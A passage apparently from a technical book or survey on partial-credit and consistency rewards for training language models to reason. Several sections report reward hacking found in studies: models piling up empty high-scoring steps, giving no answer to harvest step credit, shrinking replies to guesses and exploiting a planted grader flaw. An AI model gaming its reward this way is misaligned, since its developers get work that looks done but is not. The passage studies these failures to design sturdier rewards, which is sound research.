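Stopping credit at the first error works best when correct steps tend to lead toward an answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar reward on tasks where a model acts over many turns. A language model found the first wrong turn in each failed attempt, and all earlier turns earned credit, with the earliest earning the most. They compared the results with those of GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same situation.

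On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the reward raised success by 3.2 points. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it lowered the task score by 42 points because the model could earn credit for sensible browsing without buying anything. On search questions, success fell to zero. The model earned credit for searching but not for answering, so it gave no answer in 96% of attempts. These were early experiments with varying set-ups, but they show the risk that a model will collect credit for intermediate steps without finishing the task. VPPO reduces this risk in mathematics by making a correct answer worth twice as much as a good prefix.

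Splitting an attempt at its first error also gives no credit for useful work after that point. *Know When to Stop* (2026) points out that a single split does not capture reasoning in which the answer changes several times. If a model corrects its first mistake but later makes another and fails, VPPO penalizes the correction along with everything else after the first mistake.

Chen and colleagues' main method, DARS, instead lists the conditions for success and records which depend on which. An error removes credit for the condition it breaks and reduces credit for any that depend on it, while unrelated work keeps full credit. Fixing the error restores the credit. The reduced credit is the original multiplied by exp(−λd), where d is the number of links to the nearest broken condition and λ sets how quickly credit falls with distance. With λ = 1, a completed condition keeps 37% of its credit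 if it is one link away and 14% if it is two links away.

On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 90.2% with no reduction in credit for steps that depend on an error, 94.3% with λ = 0.5 and 91.4% with λ = 1. The rate was 84.2% when dependent steps received no credit, which is the closest equivalent to stopping at the first error. The milder penalties may have done better because dependent steps still contain something useful, or because they limit the damage when the annotating model marks a correct step as wrong. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

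## Giving credit for consistency between steps and attempts

Every design so far needs a way to recognize correct work, such as a reference solution or a model trained to spot errors. Consistency is easier to measure because it can be checked without knowing the right answer. Researchers use the word for three properties, which differ in how strongly they indicate correctness.

Steps are consistent with one another if each follows from the ones before it. In the pens problem, attempt B's last step is locally consistent because it follows from the third step, but the profit is wrong because the takings in the third step are wrong. Attempt D has no further errors after its first step (20 − 6 = 14, 14 × 2 = 28 and 28 − 100 = −72). Consistent steps guarantee a correct answer only if they start from a correct reading of the problem. A step that doesn't follow, such as 96 − 6 = 88 in attempt C,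 is better evidence than one that does, because it is an error whatever the final answer is.

Reasoning is consistent with the stated answer if it leads to that answer. All four attempts pass this test, although two of the answers are wrong. A mismatch, such as working that arrives at $80 followed by "The answer is $90", shows that there is an error, but not whether it is in the reasoning or the answer.

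Attempts are consistent if they reach the same answer. A and C agree on $80, so a majority vote picks the right answer, but it also counts C's reasoning as equal to A's. Agreement is evidence of correctness only when wrong attempts tend to reach different answers. If two more attempts repeated B's multiplication error, $90 would win the vote.

### Attempts that keep pointing to the same answer

A majority vote ignores how each attempt reached its answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, developed a reward called CoVo that also looks at the steps, still without using correct answers. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a program collects the different final answers. Before each step of each attempt, the program uses the model's own probabilities to measure the distance to every one of those answers:

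distance to an answer = −(average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the text so far)

The nearest answer is the one the model finds most probable at that point. An attempt with T steps has T such points, numbered from 0, and

consistency = points at which the attempt's own answer is nearest ÷ T

volatility = number of the last point at which another answer is nearest ÷ T

The table applies these formulas to the pens problem, using invented nearest answers.

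| Attempt | Nearest answer before each step | Consistency | Volatility | CoVo reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 80, 80, 80, 90 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 80, −72, −72, −72 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Attempt D gets three times the reward of attempt B, even though B contains more correct work, because D settles on its wrong answer early. C gets the same reward as A because attempts with the same answer get equal rewards.

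The simplest way to combine the two numbers is to subtract volatility from consistency and average the result over all attempts with the same answer. Zhang and colleagues were concerned that one unusual attempt could distort this average, so they instead treat each attempt as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the number of arrows, so arrows at different angles partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that an increase in one attempt's consistency never raises this reward by more than it would raise the simple average.

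However, volatility affects the length of the sum only through differences between attempts. B is alone in its group, so its volatility has no effect, and a group whose attempts all waver until late is not penalized. The angles can differ by at most 1 radian, which limits the cancellation to about 12%, so the reward is close to the group's average consistency.

Consistency separates right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it averaged 0.82 for correct attempts and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Part of this gap probably reflects information already in the majority vote, since an answer the model gives often is likely to be nearest from the start.

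Zhang and colleagues trained three models on mathematics questions without answers and added a bonus for improbable steps to keep the attempts varied. The averages below are calculated from their results on seven tests of mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO with correct answers | Majority vote | CoVo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.8% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 45.6% |
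| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 51.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.1% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 64.0% |

CoVo did as well as training with correct answers, and majority voting did almost as well. On the largest model, CoVo's entire lead over GRPO comes from one extra problem on a 40-question test. Replacing the arrows with the simple average lowered the two smaller models' average scores by 0.2 and 0.8 points. CoVo had a clearer advantage in stability, as its rewards stayed accurate during training while those from voting became less reliable.

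### Reasoning that supports the stated answer

Training on final answers can make a model's answers less consistent with its reasoning. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and videos. A second language model judged whether each stated answer fitted the reasoning.

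Plain GRPO raised accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, from 68.0% to 70.4%, but the share of answers consistent with the reasoning fell from 85.2% to 81.3%. On MMVU, a video test, that share fell from 82.3% to 79.7%, and accuracy fell from 61.3% to 60.8%. Human experts checked 50 answers per test and found that consistency fell by 6 and 4 points, or only three and two answers.

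The proposed remedy, Answer-Consistent Reinforcement Learning (ACRE), tests the model's reasoning by having a program shuffle the answer options and the model answer again from its original reasoning. If that reasoning identifies an option, the model should be able to find it in its new position. ACRE then adds a consistency reward with four cases: both answers right, exactly one right, the same wrong option twice, or two different wrong options. The last column assumes that a correct first answer is worth 1 and leaves out the reward for format.

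| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

ACRE raised the share of fitting answers to 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU. Accuracy averaged 63.7% on three video tests, compared with 61.5% for GRPO, and 59.8% on two mathematics tests, compared with 58.3%. Training took 24% more processor time.

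Much of this gain may come from partial credit. An attempt with a right first answer loses only 0.1 if the second is wrong, while an attempt with a wrong first answer gains 0.9 if its reasoning leads to the right option after the shuffle. Such attempts are common. In an earlier video model, Huang and colleagues found correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of MMVU responses. When they raised the 0.9 to 1, which removes the penalty for inconsistency after a right first answer, the model still scored 64.5% on MMVU, compared with 65.6% for the chosen setting and 60.8% for GRPO. They chose the settings on MMVU, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

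The shuffle test also measures something different from the judge. On MMVU, GRPO raised the share of answers that stayed consistent after shuffling from 31.4% to 49.8%, even though the judge found more mismatches. The starting model's reasoning often ended by naming a letter, such as "(C)", which pointed to the wrong option after a shuffle. Some of ACRE's further rise to 74.6% may therefore come from not naming letters.

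### Attempts that would teach the model similar things

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, compare attempts by how each would change the model. For every token, their method, G²RL, uses the model's final layer to compare the token it wrote with the tokens it expected. Averaging these differences over an attempt gives a rough direction for the update that the attempt would produce. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Then

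novelty = √(1 − weighted average of squared similarities to the other attempts)

reward = r × (1 + λ × rescaled novelty)

Here r is 1 for a correct attempt and −1 for a wrong one, and λ sets the strength of the effect. A correct attempt counts about 7.4 times as much as a wrong one in the weighted average. With λ = 1 and novelty rescaled from 0 to 1 within the group, the most unusual correct attempt gets +2 and the most typical one gets +1. A wrong attempt gets −1 if it closely resembles the correct ones and −2 if it resembles no other attempt.

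Liang and colleagues regard wrong attempts that resemble correct ones as near misses whose direction is still worth following. Their rescaling never makes the penalty lighter than the usual −1, so near misses are penalized less only relative to other failures. Because the similarities are squared, an attempt pushing in exactly the opposite direction also counts as similar. When every attempt in a group is wrong, there is no correct one to resemble, so the formula penalizes typical failures least and unusual ones most.

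Exploration nevertheless became more varied. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the average similarity between attempts fell from 0.208 with GRPO to 0.064, and the share of pairs with opposing directions rose from 5.9% to 28.1%. Similarity in meaning, measured with a separate model, rose slightly from 0.738 to 0.769, so the method hadn't simply made the text more random.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, single-attempt accuracy on that test was 20.1%, compared with 10.0% for GRPO, and pass@16 was 45.0%, compared with 32.5%. Other ways of encouraging variety had already achieved most of the single-attempt gain. A bonus for randomness reached 16.1%, and a bonus for differences in meaning reached 17.5%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the softer penalty for near misses from the effect of the bonus for unusual correct attempts.

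### How agreement goes wrong

A model's sampled answers to a question can all have the same meaning and all be wrong, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error.

Reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. The chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, and rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model on MATH-500. The overall harm to voting was small because reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the models solved less than half the time from 36.9% to 13.6%, though the remaining errors were harder for a vote to remove.

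Rewarding agreement adds another problem, because a model can increase agreement by making its attempts alike. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most common answer toward 1 whether or not that answer is right. On the 2024 AIME, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster when rewards came from voting than when they came from correct answers, but without a matching rise in accuracy.

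In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that a general habit, such as preferring one value, is rewarded on every problem at once, while a change that affects one problem is rewarded only on that problem. It cites experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

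He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that rewards drawn from a model's own outputs first raised accuracy and then lowered it. They count CoVo among these rewards. In their analysis, such rewards make the model's likely answers even more likely, which helps only if those answers tend to be right. That fits the experiments by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where majority voting improved only a model with extra mathematical pretraining. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve in those experiments, but it gained about three points from voting in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the training set-up evidently matters too.

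Wrong votes don't always do harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that their effect depends on whether the errors across a batch of problems have something in common. He et al. also found that training on small problem sets could avoid collapse even when every initial majority was wrong.

### Reward models that recognize coherence

A trained reward model can also mistake consistency for correctness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to reward models by removing the question, pairing the solution with a different question, changing the question's numbers, or cutting some or all of the steps. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing all the steps changed them most.

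They then used the scores to pick one of several solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests when picking from eight solutions per problem by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 16 by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| What the reward model reads | Llama, outcome reward model | Llama, PRM | Qwen, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 24.8% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
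| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% | 66.5% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| Question and second half of the steps | 32.2% | 30.8% | 65.5% |
| Question and first half of the steps | 32.6% | 29.7% | 64.6% |
| Full solution with a different question | 24.0% | 23.2% | 65.4% |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 81% of the improvement from choosing among attempts. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is internally consistent. But the solutions may have supplied the missing information, since they usually restate enough of the problem to reveal what it was. The Llama results with a different question also show that those reward models do compare the solution with the question. The missing question matters for Attempt D, because "12 + 8 = 20 pens" could begin a correct solution to another problem. A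 designer who plans to reward steps with a PRM can run the same test on it first.

### When to use consistency as a reward

Rewarding consistency is safest when the designer knows the correct answers and rewards correctness more, as ACRE does. Even then, the credit for repeating a wrong answer has to be small. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered ACRE's accuracy on MMVU from 65.6% to 62.9%.

When correct answers aren't available, agreement between attempts can serve as a reward for short training runs on small problem sets if the model's most common answers are usually right. A small labeled sample is enough to check this beforehand. The same sample can show when to stop training, which is when agreement keeps rising but accuracy doesn't.

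In other cases, consistency should only be a check. A step that doesn't follow, or an answer that contradicts the reasoning, marks an attempt for closer inspection, but passing the check should earn no reward. Such checks are also useful before training. Rahman and colleagues found that models whose reasoning supported their answers learned more from weak rewards. Training a Llama base model on worked reasoning beforehand made its reasoning support its answers better and allowed it to gain from majority voting.

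Rewarding agreement calls for the most caution when every attempt in a group is wrong. A majority vote or CoVo can then only favor one wrong answer over another, and CoVo may favor an attempt like D over one like B, so agreement is a poor substitute for partial credit in these groups.

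## Combining partial credit with the final-answer reward

A designer who can score the steps of an attempt must also decide how to combine that score with the final-answer reward. The step score can replace the final-answer reward, make up a fixed share of the total, or make up a share that fades out during training. The designer can also count it only when the final answer is right, or only when every attempt in a group is wrong.

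The table applies these options to the pens problem. The step score is the share of the three intermediate results (96, 90 and $180) that an attempt gets right, so A scores 1, B 0.67, C 0.33 and D 0.

| How the step score counts | A | B | C | D | B and D in an all-wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | tied |
| Replaces the final-answer reward | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | B ahead |
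| Makes up 40% of the reward | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 | B ahead |
| Makes up half the reward, only when the answer is right | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | tied |
| Used only when every attempt fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B ahead |

A share that fades out starts in the 40% row and ends in the top row.

### Replacing the final-answer reward

Agrawal and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with the product of a PRM's step scores for each attempt. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved 14.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. On GSM8K it solved 31.2%, compared with 71.1%.

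Replacing the final-answer reward does not always fail this badly. The same method reached 36.2% on MATH-500 when it used the Math-Shepherd PRM instead of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM scores alone reached 61.0%, compared with 61.7% for GRPO. Its training updated only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the model could drift. Before the model began writing "Thank you," Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule outperformed a final-answer reward for a while.

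The underlying weakness is that training doesn't correct the PRM's mistakes, which are most common on hard problems, where a model most needs partial credit. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on the olympiad-level and DAPO-MATH problems, where many correct solutions scored low.

### When a wrong answer can outscore a right one

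The usual compromise is a weighted sum, in which w is the weight on the steps:

reward = (1 − w) × final-answer reward + w × step score

A wrong attempt earns w times its step score. A right attempt earns 1 − w plus w times its step score. The wrong attempt therefore earns more when

step score of the wrong attempt − step score of the right attempt > (1 − w) ÷ w

At w = 0.6, a wrong attempt earns more than a right one if its step score is more than 0.67 higher. For example, a wrong attempt with a step score of 0.95 earns 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, while a right attempt with a step score of 0.2 earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. At w = 0.8, the weight in the Mixed baseline that Liu and colleagues compared with VPPO, the gap only has to be just over 0.25.

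A wrong attempt outscores a right one only if its step score is higher by more than (1 − w) ÷ w, where w is the weight on step scores. That threshold is above 1 when w is below 0.5, so if step scores lie between 0 and 1, no wrong attempt can outscore a right one. At w = 0.5, they can tie. *S³-R1* uses this weight, so an agent that finds every document but answers wrongly gets the same reward as one that finds none but answers correctly.

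The limit on the weight depends on the range of the step scores. If they run from −1 to 1, two attempts' scores can differ by as much as 2, so the weight has to stay below a third. If the step score is a sum over steps, no fixed weight is safe, because a longer attempt can always earn a larger sum.

### Why a small weight may not be enough

The inequality compares two finished attempts, but training also depends on how often each kind of attempt succeeds. Suppose a model can either try for the answer, which succeeds with probability p and earns no step credit, or collect full step credit every time without ever answering correctly. The first earns (1 − w) × p on average, and the second earns w. At w = 0.1, collecting step credit earns a higher average reward on any problem the model solves less than 11% of the time.

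GRPO makes this worse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* proved that when every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels a small weight. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for a simplified model with three possible behaviors and groups of eight attempts. When trying for the answer succeeded at most 20% of the time, training ended up favoring the easy reward at every weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the weight on the answer.

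They then trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for using fewer than 200 tokens. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@4 of 20.2%, compared with 48.1% when it trained on correctness alone. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 21.3%, compared with 63.4%. Its average response shrank to nine tokens, which is only enough for a guess.

In another experiment, the team planted a flaw in the grader that gave extra reward for negative answers. The smaller model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed this. The larger model avoided the problem at a weight of 0.1, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

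These experiments are close to a worst case for partial credit. Brevity and minus signs are easy to produce and have little to do with solving the problem, whereas correct steps usually help a model reach the answer. The warning applies most directly to step scores that a model can raise with little effort, such as credit for an easy opening sub-question or for tidy formatting.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried multiplying the final-answer reward by a number between 0 and 1 and adding it to every step's PRM score. Larger multipliers brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. However, a multiplier of at most 1 leaves the PRM with at least half the combined weight, so they did not test the smaller PRM weights that the inequality supports.

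### Fading the step score out

A designer can use step scores early, when the model rarely succeeds, and remove them before it learns to exploit them. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this on editing movie trailers in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, inspected footage and used editing tools over many turns. The four types of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. The researchers trained the model on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six others.

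One language model graded the finished edit, and another scored each turn as +1, 0 or −1. GRPO computed an advantage for the finished edit, and a second advantage compared each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task:

advantage of a turn = advantage of the finished edit + λ × advantage of the turn's score

With λ fixed at 0.5, the turn scores rose through all 50 training updates, but the grades for finished edits fell after update 30. The model inspected more footage and called more tools, and it often reached its turn or text limit before delivering anything. A λ of 0.5 gives the turns only a third of the total weight, but the inequality does not prevent this problem. The method standardizes the two parts separately, so a large turn advantage can outweigh a small advantage for the finished edit.

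In the second version, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30:

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (update − 20) ÷ 10)³

Because of the cube, most of the drop in λ comes early. At update 25, halfway through, λ is down to 0.0625. From update 30 onward, only the finished edit counts toward the reward.

The first column of scores below shows the average across the three shorter task types. Its fixed-weight figure is approximate, worked out from the overall average.

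| Training | Choosing, ordering and trimming | Sound and transitions | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.388 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Finished edit only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.41 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, faded out | 0.568 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

On the three shorter types, fading scored 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the finished edit alone. That small lead comes entirely from the ordering tasks, since fading did slightly worse on the other two. The gain was much larger on sound and transitions tasks, which took the starting model an average of 87 turns. The judge marked 36% of those turns as harmful and 17% as useful, compared with 9% to 12% harmful and 43% to 55% useful on the other types. Turn scores may have helped most on sound and transitions because a single score for a whole attempt is a poor training signal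 when good and bad turns are so mixed.

Each method had only one training run, so the differences could partly reflect chance. The faded run also branched off from the fixed-weight run at update 20. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, which a designer starting a new task would not know.

A very different schedule worked for search questions. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, rewarded a search agent for gathering enough evidence, reasoning well and correcting wrong answers, in addition to the final answer. They multiplied the extra rewards by

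1 ÷ (1 + exp((step − 0.9T) ÷ 10))

where T is the total number of training steps. The multiplier stays near 1 for most of training, is 0.5 at the 90% point and then drops quickly. The finished agent gave exactly correct answers more often than Search-R1 on all four test sets, though this comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule. Their method also penalizes some attempts whose reasoning and answer scores disagree, which may be why the extra rewards could safely last longer. The video-editing run had needed to drop its turn scores by 60% of the way through. No fixed fraction of training suits both tasks, so it makes more sense to start fading when final-answer accuracy stops rising while the step score continues to climb.

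### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

A stricter approach gives credit for steps only to attempts that answer correctly. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used it to train a model that judges which of two long responses is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature before deciding. Its reward is

reward = 1 + 0.5 × tool score, if the judgment is correct

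reward = 0, if the judgment is wrong

The tool score is 1 for choosing suitable tools and 0 otherwise, so good tool use raises the reward from 1 to 1.5 only when the judgment is right.

When Hu and colleagues rewarded tool use after wrong judgments as well as correct ones, the model searched excessively in both training and testing. When they removed the tool reward, the model wrote shorter responses, avoided searching and became less accurate. Doubling the tool reward, but still giving it only after correct judgments, made no statistically significant difference.

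Giving step credit only when the answer is correct has the advantage of being insensitive to the weight. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, gives 0.25 for a correct answer and up to 0.75 for matching the steps of a reference solution, plus small amounts for format and consistency. If these rewards were simply added, a wrong answer with good steps could score higher than a right answer with poor ones. Because the step reward requires a correct answer, a wrong attempt can earn at most 0.10, for its format.

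A correct answer still has to receive some reward by itself. When Li and colleagues rewarded only solutions that were both correct and short, pass@4 fell to 14.2% on the smaller model and 21.9% on the larger one. Correct solutions of normal length received no reward, and the models again learned to guess. When the researchers instead gave half the reward for a correct answer and the other half if it was also short, pass@4 was 45.3% and 58.1%. These scores were three to five points below training on correctness alone, with responses 33% and 44% shorter.

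The drawback is that attempts B and D both earn 0, however different their steps are. A group of all-wrong attempts is therefore still as uninformative as it was with a final-answer reward. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that stopped gaming its behavior rewards when the team made them depend on correctness. This worked because the team measured correctness by word overlap with the right answer, which gave many imperfect attempts a score above zero. If nearly every attempt scores zero, the book advises training on worked examples, adding partial credit or starting with easier problems before making behavior rewards depend on correctness.

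### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal and colleagues designed VeriGate for the all-wrong groups. It first checks the final answers of all the attempts at a problem. If some are right and some wrong, it uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. If all are right, it makes no reward-driven update. If all are wrong, it computes advantages from the PRM's step scores. On MATH, it uses the PRM for roughly two groups in five, so the PRM still has plenty of influence.

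In an all-wrong group, VeriGate first gives each step the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end of the attempt. The idea is that a step deserves credit for the reasoning it leads to, and that later scores help correct a noisy score for the step itself. The method then standardizes these sums across every step of every attempt in the group:

advantage of a step = (its sum − mean of all the sums) ÷ standard deviation of all the sums

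Every token in the step receives this advantage. Suppose a group contains only B and D, and the PRM gives 0.9 to steps that look right and 0.1 to steps that look wrong.

| | Pens bought | Pens sold | Takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, sum from here on | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, advantage | +2.31 | +0.88 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| D, PRM score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
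| D, sum from here on | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D, advantage | −0.24 | −0.40 | −0.56 | −0.72 |

The update now favors B's correct opening steps and discourages its error. But a step's advantage depends on its position as well as its quality, because later steps have fewer scores left to add up. D's last step therefore gets a lower advantage than its first, although the PRM scored them equally.

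The switch between PRM scores and final answers is also abrupt. If one of eight attempts reaches the correct answer, even through cancelling errors like C's, training uses GRPO on the final answers and again penalizes B's correct steps.

### What VeriGate's invariance result covers

Agrawal and colleagues prove that multiplying every sum in a group by a positive number a and then adding a number b does not change VeriGate's advantages. The mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation, so a and b cancel. For example, if a stylistic habit makes the PRM score every step of every attempt 20% higher, the model gains nothing from it.

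This result applies only to the sums, not to the PRM's original scores. If a habit adds 0.1 to every step's score in a four-step attempt, the sum from the first step to the end rises by 0.4, while the sum for the last step rises by only 0.1. This uneven increase shifts the advantages toward early steps and longer attempts.

The result also does not cover differences between attempts, which drive training. If D adds eight correct but useless restatements that each score 0.9, the sum for its first step rises from 0.4 to 7.6, far above B's 2.0. VeriGate would then reinforce D's misreading of the problem. The model will have already learned such a trick by the time every attempt uses it equally, which is when it stops giving an advantage.

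Ordinary GRPO also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so it has the same invariance for whole-attempt scores. The theorem therefore cannot explain why VeriGate did better than training on one PRM score per attempt. The experiments suggest that most of the difference comes from limiting when the PRM applies.

### What removing each part did

The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on MATH.

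| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final answers only | 39.8% | 71.1% | 15.1% |
| One PRM score per attempt, in every group | 14.2% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| One PRM score per attempt, only in all-wrong groups | 39.6% | 71.0% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate, but using the PRM in every group | 34.0% | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| VeriGate, but without summing later scores | 38.4% | 70.9% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 41.6% | 72.1% | 27.7% |

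Restricting the single PRM score to all-wrong groups raised MATH-500 accuracy by 25.4 points, from 14.2% to 39.6%. With that restriction, VeriGate's step-by-step advantages added only two points. When the PRM was used on every group, they added almost 20 points, so they too offer considerable protection in that case.

VeriGate's gain over GRPO on MATH-500 is nine problems out of 500, which could be chance. Its gain on AMC, a set of competition problems, is larger and accounts for most of the paper's headline improvement of about 20%, which is an average of relative gains. But the AMC percentages fit a test of 83 problems. If the test was that size, VeriGate is only two problems ahead of the single PRM score with the same restriction. Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes GRPO's normalization and uses no PRM, scored higher than VeriGate on MATH-500, at 44.4%, but only 15.7% on AMC.

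Both models were trained with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. To test whether they had learned to reason better or only to get higher scores from that PRM, Agrawal and colleagues scored the models' solutions with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd.

| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PRM score per attempt | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

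Training on one score per attempt produced solutions that scored well with the training PRM but poorly with the second. VeriGate's solutions scored lower with the training PRM and about four times higher with the second, which suggests that they relied less on one PRM's quirks. This comparison provides little evidence about whether the reasoning was better, because both models got almost every answer wrong. Math-Shepherd is also a weak evaluator, as its low *ProcessBench* score suggests.

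### Choosing when step scores should count

Rewarding steps only when the final answer is right protects best against gaming, because an attempt with a wrong answer gets no credit for better-looking steps. It also lets a model learn from groups in which every attempt is right, by favoring A over C, which VeriGate does not do. But on a problem set like DAPO-MATH, where every attempt is wrong in most groups, most of the problems would provide no training signal.

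VeriGate supplies that signal, but in all-wrong groups it comes entirely from the step score. Under GRPO, a weighted sum with a very small weight on the step score has much the same effect. The final answer dominates in mixed groups, while in all-wrong groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the small weight. The collapses in Li and colleagues' experiments could therefore happen with VeriGate too, since restricting a reward to all-wrong groups does not make it harder to game there. Checked intermediate results are the safest choice for these groups. If only a PRM is available, the designer should first test it on failed attempts at the hard problems, where its scores will matter most.

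A reward can also use both conditions, since one applies to right answers and the other to groups that have none. In the pens problem, A would then score above C, and in groups where no attempt succeeded, B would score above D. B and D would still tie in mixed groups, but the model can already learn from the right answers there.

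## How partial credit is gamed, and how to tell

A model can raise a final-answer reward only by producing an answer that the checker accepts. Partial credit adds a score for each step, and the model can raise these scores without solving the problem. Gaming the scores is also easier to learn than solving the problem. On a hard problem, the model may need hundreds of attempts to find one right answer. But in any group of attempts, some wrong ones will score slightly higher than others because of their wording or length, and GRPO immediately reinforces those.

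A PRM that ranks finished solutions well can still be a poor reward. Those solutions usually come from a model that never trained against the PRM, so they rarely contain text that it badly overrates. Training against the PRM keeps changing the model until such text is common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if a PRM rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

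In the known cases, models exploit four weaknesses in the reward. The table shows what each could lead to in the pens problem.

| Weakness | What the model might write | What changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer prefers certain wording | D's wrong working in more formal language | Rewording an attempt lowers its score |
| Extra steps add to the total | D's wrong working, then correct restatements of the question | Attempts get longer |
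| The scorer only penalizes errors | "Let's work through this carefully" and nothing more | Attempts get much shorter |
| Intermediate work earns credit without an answer | 96, 90 and $180, then repeated checks up to the token limit | Fewer attempts give an answer |

Two models collected partial credit without finishing their tasks. Chen and colleagues' search agent stopped answering questions, and the video-editing model ran out of turns before delivering anything. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts right answers reached through wrong steps as gaming, although rewarding only the final answer produces those too.

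### Repeating steps that score well

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented repetition early on in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, rewarding it with 5 points for a right answer plus the sum of a PRM's step scores, each at most 1. The final-answer reward alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems.

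The model had learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Plug numbers into formula" without giving a formula, and these scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were single words or an emoji and scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the total. The total reached 146, about 29 times the reward for a right answer.

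Empty steps may have scored above zero because of how Gao and colleagues labeled steps. They counted a step as correct if any of eight completions from that point reached the right answer, and an empty step doesn't prevent a completion from reaching it.

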